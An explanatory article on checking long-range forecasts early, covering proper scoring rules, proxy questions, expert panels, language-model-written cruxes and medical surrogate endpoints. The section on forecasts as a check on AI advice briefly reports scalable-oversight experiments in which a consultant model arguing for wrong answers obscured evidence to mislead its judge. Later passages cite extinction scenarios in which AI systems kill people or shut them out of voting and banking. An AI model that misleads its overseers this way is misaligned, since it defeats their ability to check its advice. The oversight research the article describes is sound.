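# Resolving long-range forecasts early: proxy questions, expert panels, AI judges and retroactive assessment

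## Why can long-range forecasts not be checked in the ordinary way?

A forecasting question asks how likely a future event is, in wording exact enough for people to agree later on whether it happened. The question's writer also sets the resolution criteria, which define which events count as which answer and usually specify a date and a data source. Forecasters then submit probabilities. When the date arrives, someone resolves the question by comparing the evidence with the criteria and declaring the answer. Organisers treat that answer as the ground truth and score every forecast against it. The whole cycle takes weeks for a question about next month's inflation figure. A question about 2046 cannot be resolved for twenty years, and some questions are never resolved.

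### From a probability to a score

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a large forecasting website, starts with the most obvious rule, in which the score equals the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. This rule rewards exaggeration. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a weather forecaster who thinks sun is 70% likely, cloud 20% and rain 10%. Her expected score is 0.54 if she reports those probabilities and 0.70 if she reports that sun is certain.

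Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she actually believes. The two main rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. A perfect score is zero, and all others are negative. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review, credits the Brier score to a 1950 paper by Brier and describes how researchers in the 1970s developed proper scoring rules into a general method for assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology.

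If a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and reports 80%, her expected Brier score is 0.8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.16. The table compares this with her expected score if she overstates her confidence.

| She reports | Naive score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.17 | −0.54 |
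| 100% | 0.80 | 0.20 | minus infinity |

The pattern holds for any belief. If she believes q and reports p, her expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term depends only on how uncertain she is, and the first is zero only when p equals q. The two proper rules differ mainly in how they penalize confident mistakes. A Brier score never exceeds 1, but on the logarithmic score, by Metaculus' figures, moving from 99% to 99.9% gains a forecaster 0.009 if she is right and loses her 2.3 if she is wrong.

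Both formulas need a value for y. They reward honesty only if the forecaster expects somebody to supply it while the score still matters to her.

### What a late answer costs

In *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts*, a talk at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, Tereick says that organisers use resolutions to pay forecasters according to accuracy, find out which forecasters are accurate, and give feedback so that forecasters can learn.

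Long delays weaken the incentive to forecast well and make it slower to find out who is accurate. A sponsor can promise a prize for 2046, but the forecaster has to do the research now and may doubt that anyone will still be running the contest then. Finding out who is accurate also takes many resolved questions. According to *the forecasting proficiency test*, a Telling the Future post by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, it takes on the order of 100 questions to tell steady accuracy from lucky guessing. That project, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's entry in a series of US government forecasting tournaments, needed nine months to build such records. With twenty-year questions, the first list of good forecasters would take twenty years. If the forecasters were AI models, the list would rank models that nobody had run for most of that time.

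Long-range questions also delay feedback. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, treat rapid feedback on accuracy as a prerequisite for learning, and they describe the resulting problem as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions about the near future resolve cleanly, but it is debatable how much they bear on the decision. The questions that policymakers most need answered may take decades to resolve, long after the decision has been made.

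### Forecasts as a check on AI advice

The difficulty of checking long-range forecasts matters for AI because forecasts offer a way around the problem of scalable oversight, which is how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. In an experimental set-up called consultancy, a single model argues for an answer and a less capable judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares this set-up to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. In the experiments it reviews, when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges did worse than under debate, where two models argue for opposing answers. In human consultancies, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

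People can score forecasts without judging the arguments behind them. An official who cannot follow an AI model's epidemiological reasoning can still ask it for a hundred predictions about next quarter's hospital data and then score them. AI systems now do well on tests of this kind. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points per question. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, cites the Forecasting Research Institute's July announcement that AI agents had probably matched skilled humans on its benchmark. Both comparisons required questions that had already resolved.

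Long-range forecasts cannot be checked against outcomes for years. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* asked two AI forecasting systems whether the rate of respiratory infections such as colds would halve by 2040. The systems gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (a generalist with a record of high accuracy in past tournaments) gave 5–10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the wording. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though forecasters who rely on the same evidence can share the same mistake. Waiting until 2040 might not settle the question either. According to one system's explanation, the United States has no routine surveillance of colds across the population, so even a real fall might be hard to demonstrate.

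The same author then asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, a cause on which the author's movement was spending heavily. The systems estimated the chance at 1% and 2.2%. The author set these figures aside, reasoning that the systems were probably not good at such questions. That may well be right, but nobody can test it without resolved questions of the same sort, so the person taking advice must again rely on a general impression of the adviser.

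### A health ministry and four obstacles

Suppose an AI adviser tells a health ministry in 2026 that if it funds programme A, deaths from drug-resistant infections will be at least 20% lower by 2046, and that programme B would do worse. Governments already set goals of this form. *World leaders commit to decisive action on antimicrobial resistance* (2024), a joint release from the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) and three UN bodies, announced a target of cutting the estimated 4.95 million annual deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 10% by 2030.

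The claim about programme A will not resolve for a long time. Delay alone is the mildest obstacle, since we can wait, but it can mislead anyone who tries to learn from the long-range questions that resolve first. Metaculus gives the example of a question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve Yes on any day before then but No only at the deadline. Early results on such questions will therefore all be Yes, which makes forecasters who lean towards Yes look more accurate than they are.

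The claim about programme B is counterfactual as well as distant. If the ministry takes the advice and funds A, no one will ever see what B would have done. The ministry could ask for forecasts of deaths if it funds A and deaths if it funds B, then score the one whose condition is met, but the difference between the two forecasts would not measure the effect of choosing one programme over the other. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why, using the example of a mask mandate during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster may be sure that a mandate saves lives and still predict more deaths with one than without, because governments are most likely to impose mandates when deaths are already high. Similarly, if the ministry would choose B only in response to a surge in resistance, an honest forecaster would expect more deaths under B even if B were the better programme.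 The paper's remedy is to ask what would happen if the government adopted the policy at once, with everything else held equal. The ministry wants an answer to that question, but no event can resolve it. Assigning districts to A or B at random would make an average comparison observable, but only in 2046.

Even the claim about A depends on a counterfactual if the ministry reads it as credit to the programme. Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, break down the change in worldwide deaths associated with resistance between 1990 and 2019. Population growth alone would have added 1.74 million deaths a year, and falling death rates from sepsis would have removed 3.09 million. With other factors included, the net rise was only 163,000. Factors this large could make deaths fall by 20% under a useless programme or keep them from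 falling under a good one.

The adviser's sentence is also vague, which is a separate problem. "Deaths from drug-resistant infections" has at least two accepted meanings. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that 1.14 million deaths in 2021 were attributable to resistance, meaning that they would have been avoided if every resistant infection had been treatable. They estimate that 4.71 million deaths were associated with resistance, meaning that they would have been avoided if those infections had not occurred. "Lower" is also unclear, because it doesn't specify a baseline. In their most likely scenario, deaths from resistance rise by 69.6% between 2022 and 2050, so a programme that kept deaths 20% below that path would still leave them about 36% above the 2022 level. The adviser would be right if "lower" meant below the projected path, but badly wrong if it meant below the 2022 level. The ministry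 could fix most of this by specifying attributable deaths within its own borders, in 2046 compared with 2026, and naming whose estimates will count.

However well the question is drafted, the number will be hard to establish, because nobody counts deaths from drug resistance directly. Naghavi and colleagues build each estimate from five modelled quantities, including the share of each pathogen that resists a given drug and the extra risk of death that resistance brings, and they produce figures even for places with no data. They put attributable deaths in sub-Saharan Africa in 2021 at 209,000, with an interval from 161,000 to 257,000. The interval extends 23% either side of the estimate, which is more than the 20% fall the adviser promises. Errors in two years' estimates may partly cancel, so the change could be better known than the level. Later studies also revise earlier estimates. One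 study put attributable deaths worldwide in 2019 at 1.27 million, but the newer models give 1.20 million, a revision more than a quarter as large as a 20% fall. A ministry could get better evidence by funding laboratories and hospital surveillance, but it would have to start long before 2046.

### What past long-range forecasts teach

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser examined old forecasts whose dates had passed, so that he could study the accuracy of forecasts of ten years or more without having to wait. His main finding, published in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* for the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, was that very little can be learned from past exercises about how accurate such forecasts tend to be.

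Many of the forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without specifying how accurate they had to be. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. But even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, and researchers trying to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. An agency that reliably measures something when a forecast is made may also stop before the forecast falls due.

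The design of the exercises left other gaps. Forecasters seldom gave numerical probabilities, so a reader cannot tell how confident they were in the forecasts that proved wrong. The exercises rarely included a baseline, such as a simple extrapolation of the trend, to show whether the questions were hard. Incentives were weak or unclear, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, neither the people behind the most prominent studies nor their funders ever went back to check the forecasts. Few studies could show which methods had made forecasters more accurate, and it was unclear how closely the forecasts in any of them resembled those a grantmaker has to make.

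Muehlhauser also commissioned a new evaluation of old forecasts, with a target of at least 400, but its results were hard to use as well. The evaluators read every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space ground stations would have in 1985. The evaluators marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. The verdict depended on how the evaluators interpreted the forecast, even though the outcome was known.

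None of this is evidence that long-range forecasting fails. Muehlhauser found better data in Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, which included questions up to 25 years ahead. But when Tetlock reported on the study in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. Tetlock and colleagues have since published more of those results, according to a note Open Philanthropy added in March 2023.

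### Substitutes for the missing answer

Researchers and funders have proposed several ways to get some of the benefits of resolution without waiting. Organisers can ask a proxy question, which resolves earlier than the question of interest and provides information about it. They can also score forecasters against one another, as in reciprocal scoring, which rewards each forecaster for predicting the median forecast of an independent group. They can appoint a resolution panel to decide the answer by judgement, or use an AI resolver, a model that searches for evidence and determines the answer, either now or when more capable versions exist. Funders can pay for work after its results are visible, in some schemes by buying impact certificates, which are tradable claims to the credit for the work.

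## How is a short-term question chosen to stand in for a long-term one?

A proxy question lets forecasters earn a score within a few years on an event connected with the late outcome. For the health ministry, the late event, L, is that deaths attributable to drug resistance in the country are at least 20% lower in 2046 than in 2026, assuming the ministry funds programme A. Its analysts suggest using an earlier event, S, as the proxy, which is that the resistant share of infections stops rising by the end of 2029. They would still need resolution criteria that name the bacteria, the drugs and the laboratories whose results count, but hospital laboratories can already produce such figures. The proxy addresses only the delay and cannot show what would have happened under programme B.

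### Three probabilities

If S happened whenever L was going to happen, and never otherwise, the ministry could learn all it wanted to know about L by asking about S. Actual proxies fall short in two ways, which Tereick describes with terms from statistical testing. Sensitivity is the probability that S happens given that L will, written P(S|L). Specificity is the probability that S does not happen given that L will not. A proxy with low sensitivity often fails to happen when L will, and one with low specificity often happens when L will not.

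Both quantities work back from the late event to the early one. Tereick would instead ask forecasters for P(S), P(L|S) and P(L|not S), which follow the order of events. Those three numbers determine the probability of every combination of the two events, called the joint distribution. Suppose the forecasters give S a 50% chance, and give L a 60% chance if S happens and 20% if it does not. Multiplying along each row gives this table.

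| | L happens | L does not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| S happens | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| S does not happen | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The forecasters therefore give L a 40% chance overall. Sensitivity is 0.30/0.40, or 75%, and specificity is 0.40/0.60, or 67%. If the forecasters are right, a quarter of the futures in which deaths fall as promised would show no levelling-off by 2029, and a third of the futures in which the promise fails would show one.

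Question writers can usually improve one quality by giving up some of the other. Tereick points out that perfect specificity is easy to get by asking the long-range question with a near date. If deaths have already fallen by 20% in 2029, and we assume that a fall this large would last, then L is certain. But this will almost never happen, so the proxy nearly always resolves No and the ministry learns almost nothing. The next table compares this proxy with the original one and with a stricter version of the original, in which the resistant share has to fall by a tenth. The probabilities are invented, but all three rows are consistent with a 40% chance of L.

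| Proxy, resolving in 2029 | P(S) | P(L) if S happens | P(L) if not | Sensitivity | Specificity | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant share stops rising | 50% | 60% | 20% | 75% | 67% | 0.125 |
| Resistant share falls by a tenth | 20% | 80% | 30% | 40% | 93% | 0.122 |
| Deaths already 20% lower | 1% | 100% | 39% | 2.5% | 100% | 0.013 |

### Value of information

The last column reports the value of information, which is how much uncertainty about L a forecaster expects to lose by learning S. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, a test of proxy questions written by AI models, measure uncertainty as entropy: H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Entropy is 1 bit for a 50% forecast and zero for a certainty. The value of information is the entropy now minus the average entropy after S resolves:

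H(P(L)) − P(S) × H(P(L|S)) − P(not S) × H(P(L|not S))

For the ministry's proxy, H(0.4) is 0.971 bits. If S does not happen, the forecast drops to 20% and the entropy to 0.722. If S happens, the forecast rises to 60%, and H(0.6) is again 0.971. The average is 0.846, so the gain is about 0.12 bits. This gain is also the improvement the forecaster should expect in her base-2 logarithmic score on L.

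A move from 40% to 60% is informative, but it scores zero under entropy because the forecaster is exactly as unsure as before. Dai and colleagues therefore prefer to score individual updates by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. By that measure, the good news is worth 0.117 bits and the bad news 0.132. The two methods give exactly the same average over both branches.

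When one proxy is more sensitive and another more specific, the choice between them depends on the measure used. "Stops rising" and "falls by a tenth" carry almost the same amount of information, though they look very different as tests. By the Brier score they are exactly equal, since either would cut the forecaster's expected score on L from 0.24 to 0.20. Other measures can rank questions differently, so an organiser should pick a measure before collecting proposals.

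Raw bits are hard to compare between people. Someone who gives L a 0.25% chance has only 0.025 bits of uncertainty to lose, so even a perfect proxy would score low. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study of proxies for extinction caused by AI, therefore divides each person's value of information by the most that person could gain, which is the entropy of their forecast of L. On this scale, called the percentage of maximum, the ministry's proxy scores 0.125/0.971, or 13%, which means that knowing in 2029 whether resistance had levelled off would remove about an eighth of the uncertainty about 2046.

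### The link is itself a forecast

This arithmetic takes the conditional forecasts of 60% and 20% as given. Resolving S in 2029 will test the forecasts of P(S), but not those of P(L|S). Two advisers who both gave S a 50% chance will receive the same score, even if one put P(L|S) at 60% and the other at 30%. The 0.12 bits are what a forecaster expects to learn if her own conditional forecasts are right. If deaths turn out to depend mainly on improvements in sepsis treatment and hardly at all on resistance, the proxy will carry almost no information, whatever the forecasters reported.

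Averaging ratings across forecasters can hide the problem. A second forecaster might also give S a 50% chance but believe the link runs the other way, because a levelling-off now would make the government complacent. This forecaster gives L a 20% chance if S happens and 60% if it does not. Both forecasters rate the proxy at 13% of the maximum, so their average rating is also 13%. But if the organiser averages their probabilities first, L has a 40% chance whether or not S happens, and the proxy's rating falls to zero. McCaslin and colleagues calculate a rating for each person and then average the ratings, which finds questions that matter to individual forecasters. Tereick would combine the probabilities first, which better suits an organiser who wants a substitute for L because it finds questions whose answers would move the group's forecast.

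Conditional forecasts are also hard to make. Anyone who gives S a 50% chance and P(L|S) 60% must give L at least a 30% chance, because that is the probability that S and L both happen. McCaslin and colleagues had to add a check for this to their survey because their forecasters, most of them officially recognised superforecasters, often gave conditional answers that broke the rule.

### Experts write, forecasters rate

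Tereick proposes that experts write the proxy questions and forecasters supply the three probabilities. In his model, experts can divide the possible futures more finely than other people can. A microbiologist might know of a resistance gene that has begun to pass between species and ask whether it will reach hospital patients by 2029. A generalist forecaster would never think of that question, but once she has it, she may well give a better probability than the microbiologist, because forecasting skill lies in assigning probabilities to possibilities that somebody has already laid out.

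The value of information depends only on those probabilities, so an organiser can pay the question's writer as soon as the forecasts are in, before even S has resolved. But the writer is then paid for a question that raters believe is informative, whether or not it is. Paying the raters is harder. The organiser can score P(S) in the usual way, but for P(L|S) Tereick has to use a truth serum, a payment rule that compares forecasters with one another.

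Sometimes the aim is to narrow a disagreement. McCaslin and colleagues define the value of discrimination of S as the expected fall in two forecasters' disagreement about L once the outcome of S is known. They measure disagreement by how much each forecaster would gain from adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. They calculate the expected disagreement by averaging what it would be if S happened and if it did not, weighted by a compromise between the pair's forecasts of S.

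Suppose two ministry advisers agree that the long-term event L has a 60% chance if the short-term event S happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't, but one gives S an 80% chance and the other 20%. Their current forecasts for L are therefore 52% and 28%, and they will agree completely once S resolves. Now suppose they agree that S has a 50% chance. One still gives L a 60% chance if S happens and 20% if it doesn't, but the other gives L a 10% chance either way. Their forecasts for L start at 40% and 10%, then move to 60% and 10% if S happens, or 20% and 10% if it doesn't. On average their disagreement grows by about 29%, so the value of discrimination is negative, although one of them finds the question quite informative.

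Tereick found that rewarding information and rewarding reduced disagreement are not equivalent, though he had conjectured that they would be under some conditions. He sees one practical advantage in rewarding reduced disagreement. The organiser can record everyone's conditional forecasts, wait for S to resolve, and pay the question writer for the fall in disagreement that those forecasts imply, without choosing a formula for combining them. However, agreement does not prove accuracy, because forecasters can converge on the same wrong number.

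### Question clusters

One early event is rarely strong evidence about an outcome twenty years away, so organisers often ask several questions at once. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock argued in *Foreign Affairs* for asking clusters of questions, chosen so that the forecasts would show early on which of the futures planners had imagined was emerging. They wanted to combine scenario planning, which describes several possible futures without estimating how likely they are, with probability forecasting, which becomes less accurate over longer periods.

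RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes such a procedure. Analysts start with a strategic issue, list its drivers, divide those into sub-drivers where necessary, and end with signals, which are specific events or measurements that people can forecast. For the ministry, the issue would be deaths from resistant infections, and the drivers might include the supply of new antibiotics, hospital hygiene and antibiotic use on farms. A signal for the first driver might be the number of new antibiotics that regulators approve by 2029. The levelling-off of resistance would be another signal.

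After the forecasts come in, the analysts combine them in a dashboard, report or index, relying on managers and specialists to say how the forecasts interact. A stricter approach would ask for the probability of L under every combination of answers, but the number of combinations doubles with each added signal, so four signals would need sixteen conditional forecasts. The information from different signals can also overlap. If farm use and hospital resistance always move together, the ministry learns nothing from the second that it had not learned from the first.

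### Partial resolution

When a question asks in which year something will first happen, each year that passes without the event rules out part of the forecast, which an organiser can then score. Suppose the ministry asks when attributable deaths will first be 20% below their 2026 level. One forecaster puts a 30% chance on the years up to the end of 2029, and another puts 5% on them. If the event has not happened when 2030 begins, the organiser can score both of those probabilities.

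Under the logarithmic rule, the final score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to "later than 2029" plus the logarithm of the probability she gave to the correct year, given that it was later than 2029. The organiser already knows the first term, which is ln 0.70 = −0.36 for one forecaster and ln 0.95 = −0.05 for the other. The second term can't be positive, so the final score can't exceed this partial score. Since the two terms add up to the ordinary logarithmic score, a forecaster can't improve her expected total by misreporting.

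The same method works for any quantity that can only go up, such as a cumulative count of deaths, but not for the ministry's original question, because the level in 2046 could be high or low whatever happens before then. Until the event occurs, partial scores also favour forecasters who said it never would. If it has not happened by 2030, they have lost nothing and lead the ranking. By contrast, early results on the Moon-landing question could only favour people who leaned towards Yes, but in both cases a ranking made before the end mostly measures which way people lean.

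### The conditional trees study

McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute made the fullest attempt to find good proxies for a distant question. Their L was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 specialists in AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability for L, then named an event that would raise it a lot and was at least 10% likely by an early date such as 2030. They then assumed that event had happened and named another for a later date, and usually a third after that. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event changes the probability of the next and of L. The interviewers offered $1,000 for questions that proved to be among the most valuable.

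A separate team turned the experts' ideas into 75 forecasting questions, so the experts did not have to write resolution criteria. The team sometimes loosened a threshold to make the answer less predictable. Eight superforecasters then filtered the questions, spending about a minute on each, and two months later spent about twenty minutes on each question in a shorter list. With later additions, the study had careful ratings for 13 questions from the interviews and 10 of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

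Nine of the 13 interview questions scored above every popular one. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but with so few questions and raters the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). The highest-scoring question asked whether AI systems would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 without a response that experts considered effective. It scored 6.3% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

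These results show that asking experts directly for informative questions works better than taking popular ones from forecasting sites. As McCaslin and colleagues more or less acknowledge, that is an easy standard to beat, because people on those sites choose questions that interest them for their own sake. The average 2030 question from the interviews would also remove only about 1.2% of a rater's uncertainty about L.

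The highest question scores came largely from single raters. The top 2030 question asked whether AI systems would keep large numbers of people from voting, travelling or reaching their money. It averaged 3.6% of the maximum score, but one of the eight raters scored it at 25%, and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. That rater gave the event a 1 in 200 chance and said it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, which means that half of the rater's overall probability of extinction came from cases where the event happens. Without that answer, the average for the 2030 interview questions falls from 1.2% to about 0.8%. These questions still score well above the popular ones, but the ranking among them means little. After correction for multiple comparisons, no difference between individual questions on the main survey came near statistical significance.

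The ratings were also unstable. Across the 2030 questions, the correlation between the same people's ratings in the one-minute and twenty-minute rounds was 0.03. A question on whether revenue from deep learning would double every two years got zero from every rater in the first round and came second in the next. Some of the change must reflect the extra thought, and the team had reworded a few questions between rounds. But the one-minute round helped decide which of the 75 questions got a twenty-minute rating, so better ones may have been dropped. For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070 the correlation was 0.99, but a single rater had given the top question an extreme score both times, and for the lower-scoring questions the correlations were only 0.1 to 0.4.

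Forecasts of L also moved. Early in 2024, seven of the raters considered all sixteen combinations of outcomes for four leading questions. On average, they expected to become 10.7 times as concerned if all four resolved in the worrying direction, and 0.3 times as concerned if none did. In the same exercise, their average probability of extinction was 0.94%, up from 0.25% the previous July, because two of them had roughly quadrupled their estimates. This shift is comparable to the one hoped for from a good proxy, although no proxy had resolved.

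The choice of raters also matters. McCaslin and colleagues put some of the questions to 11 specialists who were worried about AI, four to six of whom answered each question. Their top-rated question was whether, by 2070, there would still be no highly capable AI system that had also passed tests of alignment, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend. The specialists, who initially put the risk of extinction at 17% on average, gave this question 14.7% of the maximum score, while the superforecasters gave it 0.4%. A proxy that one group considers important may seem almost irrelevant to the other, and the outcome of L will not show which group is right before 2100.

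People can even disagree about whether a short-term event makes the long-term outcome more or less likely. The specialists thought extinction would be 1.9 times as likely if AI systems shut people out of voting or banking on a large scale. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary objected that such a shock might frighten governments into acting, and so lower the risk. The institute acknowledged that very few experts had answered the question. It added that in its separate adversarial collaboration on AI risk, a largely overlapping group said that disasters with many deaths would make them less worried about extinction, mostly for the reason the reader gave. The difference may come from how the disaster was worded, or from which few people happened to get the question.

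McCaslin and colleagues suggest going back to the participants after the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they change their minds as they said they would. This would be worth doing because it would test whether people can predict their own reactions, though it wouldn't test whether those reactions are correct.

### Proxy questions from language models

The interviews took a great deal of labour, which language models might reduce, and a small early test was promising. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a post on joint work with Rajashree Agrawal, describes a session at a 2023 conference in which half the room wrote cruxes for hard long-range questions, such as the share of marriages in 2050 that will be between people of the same sex. The other half rated cruxes by giving conditional forecasts, without knowing which were written by people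 and which by a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. On average, they rated the model's cruxes as more informative. The post also recommends banning any crux whose criteria overlap with those of L. Otherwise a writer can propose "L happens, and so does something else", which would get a high rating just because it includes L.

A model can write questions that people find informative and still fail to identify what its own forecasts depend on. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) asked models to name in advance the points their forecasts would depend on. It then had models forecast each event many times and compared pairs of forecasts to find the points on which they differed. When the question was whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy, the advance list included whether the company would keep enough cash, but the forecasts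 differed on narrower matters, such as how much weight to give a rival's recent bankruptcy.

To compare the two lists, Reber and colleagues pooled them, grouped entries that meant the same thing, and counted the groups with entries from both lists. They then shuffled the labels and counted again to see how much overlap chance would produce. For 59 college basketball games, the real overlap was 13%, compared with 39% after shuffling. For 15 Metaculus questions, it was 40%, compared with 71%. Asking for more specific cruxes did not raise the overlap on the basketball games. The models were mostly small, and for the Metaculus questions the model that named the cruxes saw only the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches. A better-informed model might do better. Even so, an official who asks an AI adviser what would change its forecast should not rely on the answer. It is safer to run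 the forecast several times and compare the results. Many of the differences found this way concern facts that can already be looked up, such as how many turnovers a team forced in an earlier game. Those facts are worth checking at once, but they cannot serve as proxies because a proxy has to resolve later.

Dai and colleagues tested proxies against market prices rather than raters' opinions. They used 293 resolved questions from Polymarket, a betting website where the price of a bet serves as a probability. For each question, eight language models read up to ten news articles and wrote one crux that should resolve within a window of at most 30 days. Another model determined when and how each crux resolved. The score was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the average market price in the 24 hours before the crux resolved and the average in the 24 hours after. Nobody can observe how the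 price would have moved if the crux had resolved the other way, so the scores are meaningful only when averaged over many questions.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. Moments picked at random from the same windows averaged 0.007, and the largest move in each window, which could only be identified in hindsight, averaged 0.129. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. More capable models wrote better cruxes, with a correlation of 0.90 between this score and a general capability index. The test could not include the latest models because it uses past events that may be in their training data. If the trend holds, those models would probably do better, but it is hard to say by how much from a sample of eight.

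Small changes in wording made a large difference to a crux's score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, the target question was whether any would come back by the end of the year. One model's crux was whether the French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. The arrests raised the market's probability from about 24% to 43%, and the first crux scored 0.135 bits. Charges followed four days later, when the price already reflected the news, and the second crux scored 0.002 bits. Part of that gap comes from the benchmark's scoring method, which counts only the news that arrives when a crux resolves. A ministry choosing a proxy three years ahead cares about everything it will have learned by then, so it might have found the two questions almost equally useful. Wording can also change the answer.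 Among pairs of very similar cruxes that both set a numerical threshold, 24% resolved differently.

A market price reflects opinion and can move for reasons unrelated to the crux. So Dai and colleagues also gave three other models the answers to the cruxes and asked them to forecast the target questions, whose outcomes were known. With answers to the cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6, the average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. This tests the link from S to L against actual outcomes, which the conditional trees study could not do, because the targets here had all resolved by March 2026, within months of the cruxes.

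## What do medicine and economics show about early measurements that replace late outcomes?

In medicine and economics, an early measurement that stands in for a late outcome is called a surrogate. A cancer trial may use tumour shrinkage as a surrogate for survival, and a job-training trial may use employment in the first eighteen months as a surrogate for employment over nine years. The late outcome is often recorded within a few years, so researchers can estimate its link to the surrogate from records and later check whether the link held. Nobody can yet check a proxy for 2100 in this way, and its link to the outcome comes from forecasters' own conditional probabilities.

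### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition that later work still starts from. A surrogate is valid if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Let S be the surrogate, L the late outcome and Z the treatment a patient received. Prentice's main condition then amounts to:

P(L | S, Z) = P(L | S)

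Once we know the surrogate S, learning which treatment the patient had must not help us predict the outcome L. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, so P(L|S) must differ from P(L), and the treatment's effect on S must change the average risk of L. Prentice wrote these conditions for hazard rates, which measure the risk of an event at each moment among people who have not yet had it. *Informed decision-making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, gives them in that form.

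Suppose the health ministry tries programme A in randomly chosen districts. S now means that resistance stops rising in a district, and L means that deaths there later fall by a fifth. The figures in this table are invented.

| Districts | P(S) | P(L) if S happens | P(L) if not | P(L) overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the programme | 30% | 60% | 20% | 32% |
| With it, criterion holds | 70% | 60% | 20% | 48% |
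| With it, criterion fails | 70% | 35% | 5% | 26% |

In the second row, S carries the same information about L as it does without the programme. The programme raises the probability of S by 40 percentage points, and S raises the probability of L by 40 points, so the programme raises the probability of L by 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 points. An analyst who knew that the criterion held could have calculated this years before anyone counted the deaths.

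The criterion is hard to verify. Testing it requires a trial that has already measured L, and by then nobody needs the surrogate for that treatment. A trial may also fail to find a difference between P(L|S, Z) and P(L|S) because it had too few patients. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for people planning trials, treats the criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes the main requirement as a very high standard and probably unrealistic.

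*Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* discusses a subtler problem. Satisfying the criteria does not guarantee a causal link, because the surrogate and the outcome may share causes. For example, if a treated and an untreated patient have the same healthy blood pressure, the untreated patient may have been fitter to begin with, while the other needed the drug to reach that reading. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable as wholes, but not the patients within them who end up with the same reading. The criterion can therefore fail even when the drug works entirely through blood pressure, and it can hold by coincidence when the drug doesn't. Statisticians often check instead whether, across past trials, treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome.

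### The surrogate paradox

The last row of the table shows a problem worse than a weak surrogate. The programme makes S far more likely, and districts where S happens do much better than districts where it doesn't, yet the programme lowers the overall chance of L from 32% to 26%. That could happen if the programme slowed resistance by making last-resort antibiotics so hard to obtain that patients who needed them waited too long. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate that predicts a better outcome, but still does harm.

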